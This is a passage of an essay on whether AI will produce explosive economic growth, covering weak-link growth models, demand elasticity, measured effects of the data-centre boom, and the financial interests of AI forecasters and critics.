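Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible under growth theory. Normally, adding machines brings less and less benefit, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can replace the people, output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output, and growth can keep accelerating. But they think annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and even that would be extraordinary.

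Their main reason is that tasks depend on one another. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if AI designs a building in a minute, builders still need months to put it up.

A simple version of such a model shows how much the weak links matter. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all tasks at almost no cost, while people do the rest as productively as before. Suppose too that the tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Then, relative to today:

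output = 1 / (1 − s)

If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises further, to 1 / (1 − s)².

| Share of tasks AI does almost free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

On these assumptions, and with the usual 2 per cent growth continuing, AI would have to take over between 43 and 83 per cent of all tasks within fifteen years to sustain Amodei's growth rates over that period. The lower figure assumes growth of only 10 per cent and workers who change jobs easily. Automating office work alone might not be enough to produce such growth.

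The calculation leaves out extra investment and faster research, and both could add a great deal. Epoch AI built a more detailed model that includes investment and found that growth could exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. The result depends heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another, which nobody can measure until such an economy exists.

Research also has weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that automating the production of ideas with AI need not cause explosive growth if some step in research remains slow. Charles Jones thinks annual growth might exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but Conversable Economist's (2026) summary of his article forecasts only modest effects for a decade or two.

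Moll and Imas name further assumptions that double-digit growth requires. People must keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, somebody must be able to buy the extra output, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. The second assumption is a problem if wages collapse. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. If machines catch all the fish and the workers earn nothing, the owners may have little reason to catch more.

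The most pessimistic estimate is Acemoglu's. According to Faster Please's *AI's phony war?*, he expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Amodei's forecast implies an increase of 8 to 13 points, more than a hundred times as much, and the actual figure could fall well between the two. *From AI boom to economic bust* calls Amodei's figure an illusion. It supposes that AI doubles output in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up 20 per cent of the economy, and says that this would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Even so, that increase, spread over ten years, would nearly double American growth.

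### Cheaper computing and what people buy with it

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Growth will accelerate if goods made with computing can easily replace other goods, because people will then spend a growing share of their money on the fastest-improving part of the economy. If they can't, spending will shift towards the slower parts. Nordhaus ran seven tests, such as whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital was taking a larger share of income. Five found no sign of an approaching singularity. The other two did, but on existing trends it was still about a century away. His data predate the present AI boom, so they show that computers had not set off explosive growth before then, but they are weak evidence about what AI will do next.

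Quiggin reached a similar view in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He wrote that people who worked with computers felt they were living through unprecedented progress, while progress elsewhere had slowed greatly. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, no faster than a steamship would have delivered it in his great-grandfather's time. He now considers the last part of the review, on Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, the most relevant to AI.

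Elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the price of computing halves and people buy 50 per cent more, their spending on it falls by a quarter, and further progress in computing matters less to the economy. If they buy three times as much, their spending rises by half, and further progress matters more. Harford (2025) gives farming as an example of the first case in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* Farms have become so productive, and food so small a part of spending, that doubling farm productivity again would barely change output statistics.

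Mathematics may be another field with limited demand. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that no country could get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't want enough of it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be a major achievement but would have almost no buyers.

Demand for AI computing has not appeared limited so far, since companies spent far more on AI chips as computing got cheaper. But they were buying in the hope of future customers. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and thinks it needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. Whether demand is limited depends on whether revenue can grow seven-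 to tenfold.

The AI boom has so far raised American output very little. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the extra spending on data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output, but about one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. The data centres had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent. Higher share prices, which lead shareholders to spend more, brought the total to 0.6 per cent.

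Furman's figures measure the effects of building AI and investing in it. They leave out any gain from using it, which he considers real but small and debatable so far. His estimate doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, but it means nobody can cite today's boom as evidence for it. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that the productivity payoff "remains a forecast rather than an observation".

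The institute replies that output statistics miss free services. Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, arguing that people should often prefer a future in which measured output grows more slowly. For example, a cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease would be an enormous benefit but could lower measured output by closing nursing homes. Slow growth would be evidence against Amodei's growth figure of 10 to 15 per cent, but not against his forecasts for medicine.

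### Who gains from being believed

Amodei wrote in 2024 that spending too much time "talking your book", or promoting your own investments, is bad for your soul. He has large investments of his own to promote. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, shares in his company, Anthropic, began trading on 19 November 2026. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs. Faster Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of his statements read like sales pitches.

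Whatley and Agar (2025) attribute the success of such pitches to "horizon bias", the tendency to think a technology is closer than it is. They argue that a clear list of steps makes the bias worse because it leaves out whatever will go wrong. Entrepreneurs have a financial reason to make difficult projects look close enough to invest in. Elon Musk has moved the planned date of his first Mars mission from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028.

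A financial interest makes a forecast weaker evidence. Suppose the head of an AI company is 95 per cent likely to promise great benefits if they are coming, and 80 per cent likely to if they aren't. Someone who gave the benefits a 50 per cent chance should raise that only to 54 per cent on hearing the promise. Now suppose a disinterested expert is 80 per cent likely to make the same promise if the benefits are coming, and 20 per cent likely to if they aren't. Hearing it from the expert instead should raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent.

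Warnings are open to the same suspicion. Amodei reuses his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to discuss its dangers. Fisher and Severini report that Marc Andreessen, a leading AI investor who would profit from lighter regulation, has written that some company heads who warn of danger want regulations that would keep competitors out. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that people who fear AI have mostly given him the same financial advice as its admirers, such as buying shares in the chip-maker Nvidia. Both groups expect AI to be extremely powerful, so warning about it can also promote it.

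A warning is more convincing when the person giving it gives something up to act on it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He had called for slower AI development in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

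By Amodei's own forecast, delaying powerful AI is a real sacrifice. If it will deliver ten years of biological progress every year, a six-week delay postpones more than a year's worth of medical progress at today's pace. He evidently doesn't think the good outcome will happen by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

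Tech Trenches is more suspicious, because nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which counts in Amodei's favour because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

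Critics have stakes as well. Whatley and Agar were promoting a book about scepticism towards technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor had published one called *AI Snake Oil*. Critics can also be as reluctant to give up a reputation for doubt as forecasters are to give up one for vision. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* cites that prediction against his present doubts about AI.

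Economists who work for AI companies don't always hold the views that would benefit their employers. Imas, who doubts that explosive growth is near, is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to Dwarkesh. His scepticism counts for slightly more because his employer would probably gain from the opposite view. Charles Jones joined Anthropic in June 2026, but the company approached him only after he had finished his article. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario the company labels "extreme".

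Some commentators disclose their own investments. In a conversation published by Krugman (2026), Bernstein said AI was probably a bubble and that he had sold some of his investments in it. Furman, who was less sure, keeps nearly all his savings in a global share fund. But shares are a poor test of a long-range forecast, because an owner can sell them at a profit years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

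Moll and Imas have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year up to and including 2033. The threshold is safe, because they would win even if growth reached 12 per cent, which is far above their own baseline and within Amodei's range. A threshold of 8 per cent would distinguish between the two forecasts much better.
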